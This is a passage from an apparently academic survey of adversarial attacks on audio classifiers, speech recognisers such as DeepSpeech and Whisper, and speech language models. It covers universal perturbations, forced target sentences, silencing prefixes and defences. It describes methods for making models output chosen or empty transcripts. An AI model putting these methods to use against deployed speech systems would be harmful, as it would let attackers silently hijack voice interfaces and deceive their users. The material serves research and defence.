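Vadillo and Santana looked for universal perturbations in the twelve-label command classifier introduced earlier. The classifier converts each second of sound into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the spectrum compactly with 40 numbers for each of 99 short frames. Two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer then produce the scores. The classifier labels 85.5% of test recordings correctly. The attack computes gradients through the whole chain, so it produces the perturbation as a waveform.

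Vadillo and Santana adapted a greedy algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli and others had designed for images. Their search starts with a perturbation v = 0 and goes through a set of training recordings. If v already changes a recording's label, the search moves on. Otherwise, DeepFool finds a small extra perturbation that takes the recording plus v across the nearest boundary. The search adds this to v and scales v back if its Euclidean length exceeds 0.1. Vadillo and Santana also made the search keep a new v only if it changes more labels across the whole training set than the old one, because the success rate was very unstable without this rule. The search stops after five passes, or earlier if v changes 90% of the labels.

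A Euclidean length of 0.1 over 16,000 samples means a typical change of 0.0008 of full scale, or −62 dB. Vadillo and Santana made some perturbations for recordings with a single label and others for all twelve labels at once. They ran each search five times and kept the perturbation that did best on the training recordings. These are some of the success rates on new recordings, out of those that the classifier had labelled correctly:

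| Original label | Perturbation made for that label alone | Perturbation made for all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| "no" | 84% | 66% |
| "up" | 75% | 62% |
| "off" | 73% | 69% |
| "stop" | 62% | 43% |
| "left" | 50% | 0% |
| "silence" | 19% | 19% |

The perturbation made for all twelve labels changed the classifier's label for 47% of all recordings, with an average relative distortion of −36 dB. The single-label perturbations were quieter, averaging between −38 and −49 dB for every label except "silence", whose recordings are very quiet. These values are below the usual limit of −32 dB, but that doesn't guarantee that listeners will miss the perturbation. The success rates are therefore good evidence of shared structure in the classifier, but poor evidence that an attacker could exploit it unnoticed.

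Perturbations made for pairs of labels gave uneven results. One changed the predicted label for 73% of "no" recordings and 64% of "go" recordings. Another, made for "yes" and "left", changed the predicted label for 71% of "yes" recordings and none of the "left" recordings.

### Why most errors carry the same label

The wrong labels that the classifier gives explain the zeros for "left". In *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) made ten universal perturbations for a classifier of the same design, which changed 38% of labels on average. For nine of the ten, nearly all the errors were "left", "unknown" or a mixture of the two, and for the tenth, 92% were "up". Vadillo et al. call such a label a dominant class. Recordings that already have the dominant label rarely change label, because the perturbation makes the classifier more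 confident in it.

DeepFool always moves towards the nearest boundary, so the search itself doesn't favour a particular label. When Vadillo and his co-authors barred it from moving towards "left", "unknown" became the main dominant class for nine of ten new perturbations. When they barred both "left" and "unknown", "up" dominated seven times, "right" twice and "go" once. The average success rate fell from 38% to 35% with one label barred and to 34% with two. In a later version of the paper, they report that both drops are statistically significant, but the difference between 35% and 34% is not. Some label always dominates, but "left" and "unknown" seem to be easier to reach than the rest.

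The original work on images had suggested that dominant classes occupy larger regions of the input space. To test this, Vadillo and his co-authors classified a million random waveforms, with each sample drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Every waveform was classified as "silence", which was never a dominant class. This is strong evidence against explaining dominance by the total volume a class occupies. But it doesn't show which classes occupy large regions near real speech, because the waveforms were all loud hiss and sounded much alike.

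Vadillo and his co-authors next considered whether the perturbation resembles the dominant class. The classifier confidently gives a universal perturbation the dominant label when the perturbation is played without speech. This confidence rose with the success rate during the search, with a correlation of 0.79, but two quantities that both rise during a search will be correlated whatever the cause. In a second experiment, which gives stronger evidence, they searched without speech recordings for sounds of length at most 0.1 that the classifier would confidently give a chosen label. They made 100 such sounds for each label and added them to speech. The sounds made for "left" changed 33% of labels on average and those for "unknown" 30%, compared with 17% to 26% for the others. Of the recordings whose label changed, between 83% and 96% received the chosen label.

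A search that never uses a speech recording can therefore reach most of the greedy search's 38%. Vadillo and his co-authors conclude that the classifier is more sensitive to the patterns it associates with some labels, and that this difference in sensitivity determines which class dominates.

Their remaining hypothesis concerns the geometry of the decision boundary. They used DeepFool to make a separate perturbation for each of many recordings, scaled each perturbation to length one, and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the collection. In images, a few such directions account for far more than the rest. Random combinations of them change about 38% of labels, compared with about 10% for unrestricted random vectors of the same length.

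For sound, the result depends on the representation. The individual perturbations had no more in common than random noise when compared as waveforms, but after conversion to MFCCs, fewer than about 150 of the 3,960 dimensions held most of their variation. One likely reason is that sounds with the same spectrum can have very different waveforms, as with the delayed 500 Hz tone. Two perturbations can add energy to the same frequency band and still be orthogonal as vectors of samples.

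Random waveform noise also concentrates in a few MFCC directions, so concentration alone is not evidence about the decision boundary. Vadillo and his co-authors therefore compared random mixtures of the leading directions from DeepFool perturbations with random mixtures of those from random noise, all scaled to the typical size of a universal perturbation in MFCCs. Mixtures of up to 100 DeepFool directions changed about 48% of labels, while mixtures of 100 noise directions changed 17%. Mixtures of 500 DeepFool directions changed only 18%, so only a few of the directions are useful for changing labels.

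These directions also lead to the dominant classes. For 62% of the first 50 directions from the DeepFool perturbations, "left" and "unknown" together made up more than 80% of the errors. Their share reached 70% for only 2% of the directions from random noise. This is good evidence that the boundaries near different recordings lie in similar directions in MFCC space and mostly border the same two regions. However, the experiment changed the MFCCs directly, and there may be no waveform that produces exactly those changes.

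### From DeepSpeech to speech language models

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara and colleagues applied the greedy search to DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser. They replaced DeepFool with repeated gradient steps and counted the perturbation as successful on a recording when the character error rate exceeded 0.5. With a maximum change of 100 on the waveform's integer scale, the success rate was 65% in their comparison with random noise, the figure mentioned earlier, and 56% on test recordings in their main table. With a maximum change of 300, it was 89% at a relative distortion of −32 dB.

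Neekhara and colleagues take the perturbation's advantage over random noise as support for correlated decision boundaries. But noise of equal size would also do worse if the recogniser transcribed the perturbation as speech, and one of their results suggests that it did. At a maximum change of 300, the average character error rate was 1.11. The rate can exceed 1 only if the new transcript is longer than the original, so the perturbation must have made DeepSpeech add characters as well as mistake existing ones.

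*Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) describes two attacks on classifiers of environmental sounds and speech that work directly on waveforms. The first is a greedy search. The second minimises the perturbation's loudness plus a penalty for each recording in a batch that the classifier does not yet mislabel as the attacker wants. This second method succeeded on more than 85% of recordings in targeted attacks and more than 83% in untargeted ones. The paper also reports successful attacks with perturbations built from a single recording. Such a perturbation can't have averaged over the boundaries near many recordings, so it must contain something that the classifier responds to in general.

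These classifiers and recognisers date from before 2020, but universal attacks also work on larger and newer models. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested two speech language models, which pass the output of a speech encoder to a large language model. Qwen2-Audio, from 2024, uses the encoder of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, and Granite-Speech, from 2025, has its own encoder. They placed one fixed segment of sound before each recording to try to make the model output nothing. Against Qwen2-Audio, a segment of 0.64 seconds never succeeded, one of 1.6 seconds silenced the model on 96% of recordings, and one of 3.2 seconds silenced it on all of them.

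A 0.64-second segment had been enough for a medium-sized version of Whisper, so the larger model needed a longer one. Granite-Speech was harder to silence. The 3.2-second segment worked on 98.5% of recordings when the model chose the most likely next token at each step, but on only 46% when it kept five candidate transcripts and chose among them at the end.

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, added the perturbation to the speech itself, as Vadillo and Santana had done. For each of three phrases, they optimised one perturbation to make Qwen2-Audio output exactly that phrase, whatever the speaker had said. They limited the change to 2% of full scale. They used only the encoder for the optimisation, moving its output frame by frame towards the output it gave for a synthetic recording of the phrase. Averaged over three sets of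 new recordings, the success rates for the three phrases were 73%, 92% and 93%.

Random noise with the same limit never produced the phrases, but nobody would expect it to produce an exact phrase by chance. Mixing in the synthetic recording at the same level would have been a more informative comparison, because it would show how much the optimisation adds to playing the phrase quietly. The limit of 2% of full scale, about 655 on the integer scale, is also looser than the 100 to 400 that Neekhara and colleagues used in their older work. This is to be expected, because producing an exact phrase is much harder than garbling a transcript.

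Other recent papers also find that universality has drawbacks. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) finds that universal methods still need perturbations large enough to degrade the audio noticeably, and *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) notes that several highly effective attacks on speech recognisers are not entirely universal. Researchers continue to extend the approach. *DUAP* uses 500 clips to optimise one perturbation against both Whisper and a set of speaker models. Universal perturbations clearly still work on models with billions of parameters, but because the studies have different goals and limits, we cannot tell whether the shared directions have become longer or shorter.

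### Shared boundaries or a sound with a label of its own

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, conclude that a universal perturbation contains the features of a class and that the image acts as background noise, an explanation that doesn't refer to the decision boundary. They took an image network's scores for an image alone, for a perturbation alone and for the two together, and measured the correlations between these lists of scores. With a targeted universal perturbation, the combined scores correlated closely with the perturbation's scores and hardly at all with the image's. With a perturbation made for a single image, the combined scores stayed closer to the image's. Consistent with their conclusion, they made targeted universal perturbations from unrelated images, without the network's training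 data.

For a linear classifier, this account and the flat model are two descriptions of the same weights. Adding v to any recording raises the score of label j by w_j·v, where w_j is the label's weight vector. If this increase is much larger than for the other labels, the classifier labels v as j when it is played alone, and adding v moves many recordings across their boundaries with j. The claims that the boundaries share a direction and that v is strong evidence for j can differ only where the network is nonlinear.

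The command classifier fits both descriptions in MFCC space. It assigns the dominant label to its universal perturbations when they are played alone, and the directions in which its boundaries are close lead to the same label. The geometric account is weaker in waveform space, where a single waveform changes 38% of labels even though the minimal perturbations of individual recordings show no meaningful correlation. The existence of a universal waveform therefore does not imply that the minimal perturbations of different recordings are similar waveforms.

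The silencing segments fit the feature-based account better. They come before the speech and leave its samples unchanged, so they are not small steps from the recording towards a nearby boundary. Ma and her co-authors interpret such a segment as the acoustic equivalent of the token that ends a transcript. But they also trained segments to silence the model only for speakers of one gender or one language, and report that these can be highly effective. The speech can't be just background noise in those cases, because the result depends on the speaker's gender or language.

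Reversing the sign of a universal waveform v would help to separate the explanations. MFCCs depend on the energy in each frequency band, which is the same for v and −v, so the two sounds get the same label when played alone. If the perturbation's effect comes from that label, −v should change the labels of about as many recordings as v does. If the boundaries are flat in waveform space, −v should move the same recordings away from the boundaries that v pushes them across, and lose most of its effect on them. Both signs could also work if the boundaries are curved, so if −v works, two explanations remain. Choosing between them would require measuring the curvature of the boundary in an audio model, which Vadillo and his co-authors list as future research.

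## Forcing a chosen sentence from the DeepSpeech recogniser

Neekhara and colleagues counted a universal perturbation as successful once DeepSpeech got about half the characters wrong. Making the recogniser output a chosen sentence is much harder, because a single wrong letter counts as a failure. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports a white-box attack that did this for every recording they tried.

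### From frames to text

DeepSpeech splits audio into 50 frames per second and converts each frame to spectral features. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one frame to the next, then gives every frame a probability for each of 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space and a blank. People say far fewer than 50 characters per second, so most frames repeat a letter or hold a blank. DeepSpeech merges each run of identical symbols into one and then deletes the blanks. With "–" for the blank, the frames "a a b – – b" become "abb", because the blanks keep the two b's from merging.

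This method is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Any sequence of frame symbols that reduces to a text in this way is an alignment of that text. With 50 frames, the word "yes" already has about 23 million alignments. CTC adds up the probabilities of all of them:

Pr(p) = Σ_π ∏_i y_i(π_i).

Here p is the text, π runs over its alignments, and y_i(k) is the probability of symbol k in frame i. The CTC loss is −log Pr(p). Training lowers this loss for the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark which frame each letter belongs to.

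During transcription, there are too many possible texts to compute Pr(p) for each. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in every frame and reduces the result. Beam search follows several promising alignments at once and chooses the text with the highest total probability across them.

### A region with many sides

Under greedy decoding, a recording produces the alignment π if the wanted symbol beats all the others in every frame:

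y_i(π_i) > y_i(k) for every frame i and every symbol k other than π_i.

For each alignment, one second of audio gives 50 × 27 = 1,350 such conditions. The recordings that meet all of an alignment's conditions form an intersection, and the region for the whole sentence is the union of these intersections.

The distance to an intersection of regions is at least the distance to the farthest region, and it can be much larger. Suppose all 50 frames need a new symbol, and each frame's boundary is flat and at distance 1. If the shortest perturbations for different frames are at right angles, they add up as they did for universal perturbations, to a length of √50, or about 7.1. That is 17 dB louder than a perturbation for one frame, and changing one frame may be enough for an untargeted attack. The example is fairly realistic because perturbations in separate stretches of the waveform are at right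 angles, although a sound in one frame can also affect the recurrent network's output in others.

An adversarial example stays inside the region only if it meets all of these conditions. If each of 50 frames independently survives a disturbance with probability 0.99, the whole sentence survives with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. For a five-second recording with 250 frames, the probability falls to about 0.08.

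Real frames don't fail independently. If the errors cluster in a few recordings, more of the other sentences are transcribed correctly. Some errors also don't change the text. For example, turning the second "a" of "a a b" into a blank still gives "ab". So the 0.99 has to be the probability that a frame has no error that changes the text.

### Carlini and Wagner's search

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. For each one they picked ten wrong transcripts at random, leaving out any that the recording was too short to hold. For a recording x and a target sentence t, they searched for the perturbation δ that minimises

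‖δ‖₂² + c·ℓ(x + δ, t),

while keeping the relative distortion below a ceiling τ. The function ℓ is the CTC loss for the target, and c sets the balance between reaching the sentence and staying quiet. Each time the search reached the target, they lowered τ and continued, until it found no further solution. They computed gradients through the whole recogniser, including the conversion to spectral features.

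The search succeeded for all 1,000 pairs, with a mean relative distortion of −31 dB, which means the perturbation's peak is about 1/35 of the recording's. The 95% interval ran from −15 to −45 dB, or from about 1/6 to 1/180, so some pairs needed a clearly audible change.

Making one adversarial example took about an hour on a single NVIDIA 1080 Ti graphics card, so making all 1,000 one at a time would take about six weeks. Running ten searches together cut the time to a few minutes per example, though each then needed some fine-tuning.

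These perturbations are louder than necessary, because the CTC loss keeps rewarding progress in frames that are already right. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", the search makes the "A" more like an "A" as well as turning the "X" into a "D". Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the CTC loss with one that falls to zero in a frame as soon as the wanted symbol is ahead:

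ℓ_i = max( max_{k≠π_i} y_i(k) − y_i(π_i), 0 ).

(The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would lower the wanted symbol's score.) They also gave each frame its own weight c_i, so that one difficult letter did not require a large c for the whole sentence. This loss needs a fixed alignment, which they took from the example found by the first search.

The new loss reduced the mean distortion to −38 dB, or about 1/79 of the recording's peak. The examples were guaranteed to work only under greedy decoding, and beam search often transcribed them as something close but not identical to the target. Some of the 7 dB reduction therefore came from removing a margin that beam search needed. The second search also kept to one alignment out of millions, so the region that greedy decoding transcribes as the target may come closer to the recording than −38 dB.

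The single step of the fast gradient sign method could cause other errors but never produced a chosen sentence. In the example Carlini and Wagner plotted, the CTC loss along this step's direction fell quickly at first and then levelled off, while the direction found by the full search reached the target. They conclude that DeepSpeech is too nonlinear for Goodfellow's near-linear account to explain targeted examples. The failure does not fully support that conclusion, because even with flat boundaries one step need not satisfy every frame's condition. It does show that the first gradient is a poor guide to the perturbation needed to produce a whole sentence.

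### Easier and harder sentences

Each extra character in the target made the perturbation about 0.1 dB louder, or 1.2% in amplitude, so 50 more characters would add about 5 dB. Longer original sentences were easier to change, probably because an attacker can silence the unwanted sounds and keep a sequence close to the target. Carlini and Wagner found that silencing takes little distortion: a perturbation below −45 dB made DeepSpeech output nothing at all. In a short recording, the attacker has to create the missing letters.

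Carlini and Wagner also started from five-second clips of classical music, which have no transcribed letters that the attack could keep. They needed four times as many search steps as with speech, and the mean distortion was −20 dB. They also forced DeepSpeech to produce 50 characters per second, one in every frame. The target can then be aligned with the audio in only one way, and the mean distortion rose to −18 dB.

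In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to make DeepSpeech transcribe one recording from each of 109 speakers as each of 16 targets, which ranged from "yes" to tongue-twisting sentences of more than 100 characters. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the speech with that of the perturbation, fell from about 40 dB to about 15 dB for the longest targets. That is a drop of 25 dB over roughly 100 characters, more than twice the rate that Carlini and Wagner measured. The drop per character probably grows as a target approaches the limit of one character per frame. Their results include all 109 speakers for "yes" but only 47 for a sentence of 123 characters. DeepSpeech needs at least 2.5 seconds of audio to output that sentence, so some recordings may have been too short.

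### The price of surviving noise and compression

Carlini and Wagner's quietest examples lie only just inside the region that DeepSpeech transcribes as the target sentence. Adding random noise to every audio sample destroyed the chosen transcript, even when the noise was too weak to change the transcript of an ordinary recording. Examples deeper inside the region survive more noise.

To make examples that withstand noise at −30 dB, Carlini and Wagner averaged the loss over many random draws of noise during the search. The perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder, or 3.2 times the amplitude. MP3 compression has no useful gradient, so they computed gradients as if it left the sound unchanged. To survive compression, the perturbation had to be about 15 dB louder, or 5.6 times the amplitude. Carlini and Wagner give no success rates for either test, so both figures are rough. None of their examples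 still worked when played through a loudspeaker into a microphone.

| What the attacker wants from DeepSpeech | Mean relative distortion | Peak of perturbation relative to peak of recording |
|---|---|---|
| No transcript at all | below −45 dB | under 1/178 |
| A chosen sentence, greedy decoding | −38 dB | 1/79 |
| A chosen sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB | 1/35 |
| The same, surviving noise at −30 dB | about −21 dB | 1/11 |
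| A chosen sentence from music | −20 dB | 1/10 |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 1/8 |
| A chosen sentence, surviving MP3 | about −16 dB | 1/6 |

The two "about" figures add the extra 10 and 15 dB to the −31 dB average.

### Training with noise

Random noise easily breaks these examples, so training a recogniser on noisy speech might also force attackers to use larger perturbations. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) tested this in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, using four recognisers from SpeechBrain, an open-source toolkit. One added a CTC output to wav2vec 2.0, a model trained on unlabelled speech before any transcripts are used. Two were encoder–decoder models with recurrent layers, and the fourth was a Transformer, which uses attention to relate all parts of the recording to one another.

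They trained each design three times: on clean speech, on speech played up to 5% faster or slower, and on speech with these speed changes plus background noise and reverberation. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 300 recordings per model.

The full set of changes most clearly affected the two encoder–decoder models. In one, the mean relative distortion rose from −27 to −24 dB and the success rate fell from 88% to 74%. In the other, the distortion rose from −42 to −38 dB and the success rate fell from 98% to 96%. An attacker therefore needed about one and a half times the amplitude. The Transformer's distortion rose only from −56 to −55 dB, and every attack on it succeeded. The distortion for wav2vec 2.0 stayed at −35 dB. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that wav2vec 2.0 recognised noisy speech well even without augmentation because its earlier training included noisy recordings. This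 might also explain why augmentation did so little against the attack, but they did not test it.

Noise augmentation reportedly improves robustness to attacks, but the evidence is uneven. Training with speed changes alone raised the distortion of attacks on wav2vec 2.0 by 6 dB, more than any other training change, but adding noise and reverberation eliminated the gain. This suggests that separate training runs can differ by several decibels, which would be enough to explain the other gains too.

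The four designs differ by 29 dB even without augmentation. Training mattered more than design in Paiton and colleagues' image classifiers, but the training change there was a switch to adversarial training. The speech designs also differ in their output symbols, earlier training and language models, so we can't attribute the 29 dB to the network's structure alone.

### Whisper and other recent recognisers

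Many newer recognisers appear to need a quieter perturbation than DeepSpeech did to output a chosen sentence. *DistriBlock* (2023), a study of how to detect adversarial recordings, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on seven recognisers for English, German, Italian and Mandarin. The attack produced the exact target for 97% to 100% of recordings, with mean relative distortions between −31 and −54 dB. The loudest mean, −31 dB, equals the original result on DeepSpeech. The targets had the same number of symbols as the original transcripts, which may have made them easier to reach than Carlini and Wagner's random ones.

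Other studies report a signal-to-noise ratio, either for the whole recording or as an average over short segments. Neither can be used in place of relative distortion. On the same examples, Pizzi and colleagues found segmental ratios 16 to 27 dB lower than the difference between the peak levels of the speech and the perturbation. The segmental average gives a pause between words as much weight as a loud vowel, while the peak measure ignores the pause.

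Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, give the cleanest comparison of older and newer designs because they ran the same attack on models trained on the same speech. Two recognisers with LSTMs, the type of recurrent layer used in DeepSpeech, produced the target sentence for 66% and 91% of recordings, at ratios of 14 and 23 dB. Two Transformers and three versions of wav2vec 2.0 produced it every time, at 32 to 40 dB. With untargeted attacks, however, the Transformers were harder to fool than the LSTMs. Olivier and Raj had no explanation for the reversal, but it shows at least that a perturbation small enough to cause an error may still be too small to produce a chosen sentence.

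Whisper, released in 2022, has a decoder that outputs one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until a special token ends the transcript. Each token depends on those before it, so forcing a chosen sentence requires a chain of tokens, rather than a symbol in every frame as in a CTC model. If each of ten tokens has a 0.99 probability of coming out as intended, all ten do so with probability of about 0.90, but one wrong token can make all the later ones wrong too.

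In *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), Olivier and Raj attacked every size of Whisper, using 17 recordings and the target "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The first token was unusually hard to change, so they doubled its weight in the loss. The English-only models output the exact target for 76% to 100% of recordings at speech-to-perturbation ratios of 39 to 41 dB, with little difference between sizes. In the multilingual models, the ratio fell from 37 dB for the smallest to 27 dB for the largest (1.55 billion parameters), which means the perturbation became about three times as strong relative to the speech. One example took about 25 minutes for the medium-sized model on an NVIDIA A100 data-centre card.

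This is the best evidence that the distance has grown anywhere. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may be the cause, which would fit the flat results for the English-only models. But the sample is small, at 17 recordings, and the distances are upper bounds, so the larger values could mean only that the search worked less well on the large models.

More recent results for Whisper don't show the same resistance. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) tested 100 recordings per model and gave each attack 4,000 steps. Three versions of a Whisper model produced the exact sentence for 92% to 100% of recordings, at segmental ratios of 26 to 32 dB. A wav2vec 2.0 recogniser with a CTC output needed a louder perturbation, at about 18 dB. Pizarro and colleagues don't state the size of the Whisper model, so a large multilingual one could still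 be harder to attack.

| Recogniser | Source | Exact sentence obtained | Perturbation level relative to speech | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | Carlini and Wagner | 100% | −31 dB | peaks |
| Seven LSTM, Transformer and wav2vec 2.0 models | *DistriBlock* | 97–100% | −31 to −54 dB | peaks |
| LSTM models | Olivier and Raj | 66–91% | −14 to −23 dB | total energy |
| Transformers and wav2vec 2.0 | Olivier and Raj | 100% | −32 to −40 dB | total energy |
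| Whisper, English-only | Olivier and Raj | 76–100% | −39 to −41 dB | total energy |
| Whisper, multilingual | Olivier and Raj | 53–82% | −27 to −37 dB | total energy |
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | Pizarro and colleagues | 100% | −18 to −19 dB | energy by segment |
| Whisper, size not stated | Pizarro and colleagues | 92–100% | −26 to −32 dB | energy by segment |

The choice of target can matter as much as the recogniser. In *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2025) mixed two spoken commands and made four recognisers transcribe only one of them. Their attack succeeded in all 90 trials on each recogniser, at mean ratios of 28 to 37 dB. They also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on one recogniser, Conformer-CTC, starting from the unwanted command alone, and it succeeded in 44% of trials, at 16 dB. When the target is already audible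 in the mixture, the attacker only has to suppress the other voice, which fits the earlier finding that silence is the easiest target.

A sound placed before the speech, like the silencing segments that Ma and colleagues made, can also force a chosen sentence. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) trained one short sound per model to play before any recording. These sounds made Whisper large-v3 output the "OK Google" sentence for 84% of recordings, the faster large-v3-turbo for 96%, and two versions of Meta's OmniASR-LLM for 91% and 92%. The decoder outputs the target and then ends the transcript, so the real speech never appears. Exact control is therefore possible on current models, but as with the silencing segments, these success rates don't measure the distance from the speech to a boundary.

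Liu and colleagues report no such takeover of CTC models, in which a short sound mainly affects the frames near it. They made these models add a chosen phrase to the start of the transcript for 94% to nearly 100% of recordings, while the rest stayed almost unchanged.

The same difference appears when small disturbances break an adversarial example. Pizarro and colleagues made examples with 32-bit arithmetic, then tested them on the same models running in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 57% and 83% of the examples no longer produced the exact target, although error rates on ordinary speech barely changed in three of the four designs. In the CTC model, 83% of the sentences failed but only 26% of the words were wrong, so most of each target usually remained. In Whisper, 61% of the sentences failed and the word error rate was 66%, so a failed sentence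 usually lost nearly all of its words.

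## Pushing adversarial recordings back across the boundary

Attacks that minimise distortion leave their examples only just beyond a decision boundary, so a defender may be able to push an example back with a small change to the recording, often restoring the original label. Rounding errors stopped most of Pizarro and colleagues' adversarial examples from working, but rarely changed the transcripts of ordinary speech.

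### How overshoot determines survival

Suppose an adversarial example lies a distance m beyond a flat boundary, and someone adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every sample. Let n be the unit vector pointing straight back to the boundary. Only the part of the noise g that lies along n can bring the example closer to the boundary. This part is the sum of the products n_i g_i. Because the squares of the n_i add up to 1, the sum is itself Gaussian with standard deviation s, however many samples there are. The example survives if the sum is less than m, which has probability

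Φ(m/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability is 50% when m/s is 0, 84% when it is 1 and 99.9% when it is 3. Used in the other direction, the same relation lets a defender prove a minimum distance from an input to the boundary.

The invented linear classifier from the first section had a boundary distance of 0.316, so an overshoot of 10% gives m = 0.0316. Noise at −30 dB relative to full scale has s = 0.0316, so m/s = 1. The last column of the table is for a five-second sentence whose 250 frames all have the same m/s and fail independently.

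| Overshoot as a share of boundary distance | m/s | Extra distortion | One label survives | All 250 frames survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 dB | 50% | about 0% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.2 dB | 58% | about 0% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.8 dB | 84% | about 0% |
| 30% | 3 | 2.3 dB | 99.9% | 71% |

An attacker can therefore make a recording more robust to noise by adding distortion, and a single flat boundary requires little extra. The noise here is more than ten times as long as the perturbation, but nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary. A whole sentence needs more overshoot in every frame. Raising m/s from 3 to 4 would increase the survival rate for 250 frames from 71% to 99%. Even that increase doesn't account for the 10 dB of distortion that Carlini and Wagner had to add on DeepSpeech for their recordings to survive noise at −30 dB.

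The formula can also fail because the boundary is curved. Suppose the region with the wrong label is the inside of a large sphere of radius R. Noise parallel to the boundary then also moves the example toward the boundary, by about s²d/(2R), where d is the number of samples. With 16,000 samples and the same noise, this is 8/R. At a radius of 253, which is 800 times the boundary distance, this shift cancels the 10% overshoot and reduces the survival rate from 84% to about 50%. If the boundary bends the other way, the noise pushes the example deeper into the wrong region and helps it survive. Real boundaries bend both ways, so these effects partly cancel, but even a slight average curvature matters across thousands of dimensions.

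A recent noise test found much more fragility than the flat formula would suggest. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) made perturbations that keep speech language models generating output, much of it silence, until they reach a limit of 1,024 tokens. The attack changed no audio sample by more than 0.0001 and succeeded on 83% to 87% of recordings across three models, while random noise alone never succeeded. The perturbations still worked with a little random noise added, but their effect gradually faded as the noise approached the size of the perturbation.

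In the linear classifier with 10% overshoot, noise of that size would give m/s of about 11, and the example would almost never fail. Two features of the attack probably explain the difference. The search stops as soon as the output reaches the token limit, which leaves little overshoot. The attack also works only if the model continues its response at each of about a thousand steps, and noise could break the effect at any of them.

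### Attacking an example a second time

A defender usually has the model's parameters, and can use them to compute a better direction for moving the recording back across the boundary than random noise provides. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) attack the adversarial example again until its label changes, then take the new label as an estimate of the original one.

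The argument for this assumes a linear score difference. Let F(x) = w·x + b again be the score of the original label i minus that of the wrong label j. The smallest perturbation δ points along −w. At the adversarial example the gradient of F is still w, so a second attack that lowers the score of j relative to i moves along +w, opposite to δ. It crosses back over the boundary after a distance m. The defender needs only j and the gradient, not the length of δ, because they can keep moving the recording along +w until its label changes.

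Pushing an adversarial recording back across the boundary works perfectly only if the recording is close to the boundary with its original label, all other labels have much lower scores, and the model is nearly linear between the recording and that boundary. The direction doesn't have to be exact, as long as it leads into the region of the original label.

Morimoto and his co-authors tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with seven untargeted attacks, using 1,000 adversarial images for each combination. They tried three ways of making the second attack: a search along a single gradient, repeated gradient steps, and DeepFool. Every combination recovered the original label for at least 91% of images, and most for more than 99%. The lowest rate on CIFAR-10, 91%, was for LocalSearch, a black-box attack that changes a few pixels at a time and has no step for moving the example back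 towards the boundary.

The second perturbation was much smaller than the first. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations had an average length of 0.196, and a second DeepFool attack undid them with perturbations of length 0.003, or 1.5% of the original length. This is close to the 2% that DeepFool adds to its perturbations by design, so the length of the second perturbation was in effect a measure of this overshoot.

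The linear argument explains only some of the successes, however. When DeepFool attacked CIFAR-10 images that Carlini and Wagner's attack had already perturbed, it moved them almost straight back, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 between its direction and the reverse of the original perturbation. For images perturbed by LocalSearch, the similarity was below 0.01, so the two directions were almost perpendicular. These images were an average distance of 5.8 from the originals, yet a step of 0.02 was enough to recover the label in 91% of cases. The recovered images must have re-entered the original label's region at a different place from where they left it, which is possible if that region is large and surrounds much of the adversarial one.

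### What random noise shows about the boundary

A comparison with random noise gives more direct evidence of curvature. Morimoto and colleagues adapted a defence for text classifiers. They made 25 copies of each adversarial image, added random noise of a fixed length to each copy, and took the most common label. If the boundary is flat, at most about half of the noisy copies can return to the original region, so the vote should be right at most about half the time.

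HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, ends with a search that leaves the example almost exactly on the boundary. With noise of length 0.001, the vote recovered the original label for 53% to 63% of its examples, close to the prediction for zero overshoot. With longer noise, the vote recovered far more than half. On ImageNet, with noise of length 1, it recovered the original label for 97% of DeepFool's examples and 99% of those made by repeated gradient steps.

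A vote is more reliable than a single noisy copy. If each copy had a 70% chance of returning to the original label, a vote among 25 would be right 98% of the time. Even so, most copies must have returned for the vote to succeed, and a single flat boundary can't explain that. Morimoto and his co-authors conclude that the wrong label's region bulges towards the original one near these examples, as in the sphere calculation above. Noise therefore destroys such examples more easily than Φ(m/s) predicts.

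The second attack, which used gradients, was more reliable than the vote. It didn't require adjusting the noise length, whereas the vote failed when the noise was too short to cross back over the boundary or so long that it reached other labels.

### When the way back leads to the wrong label

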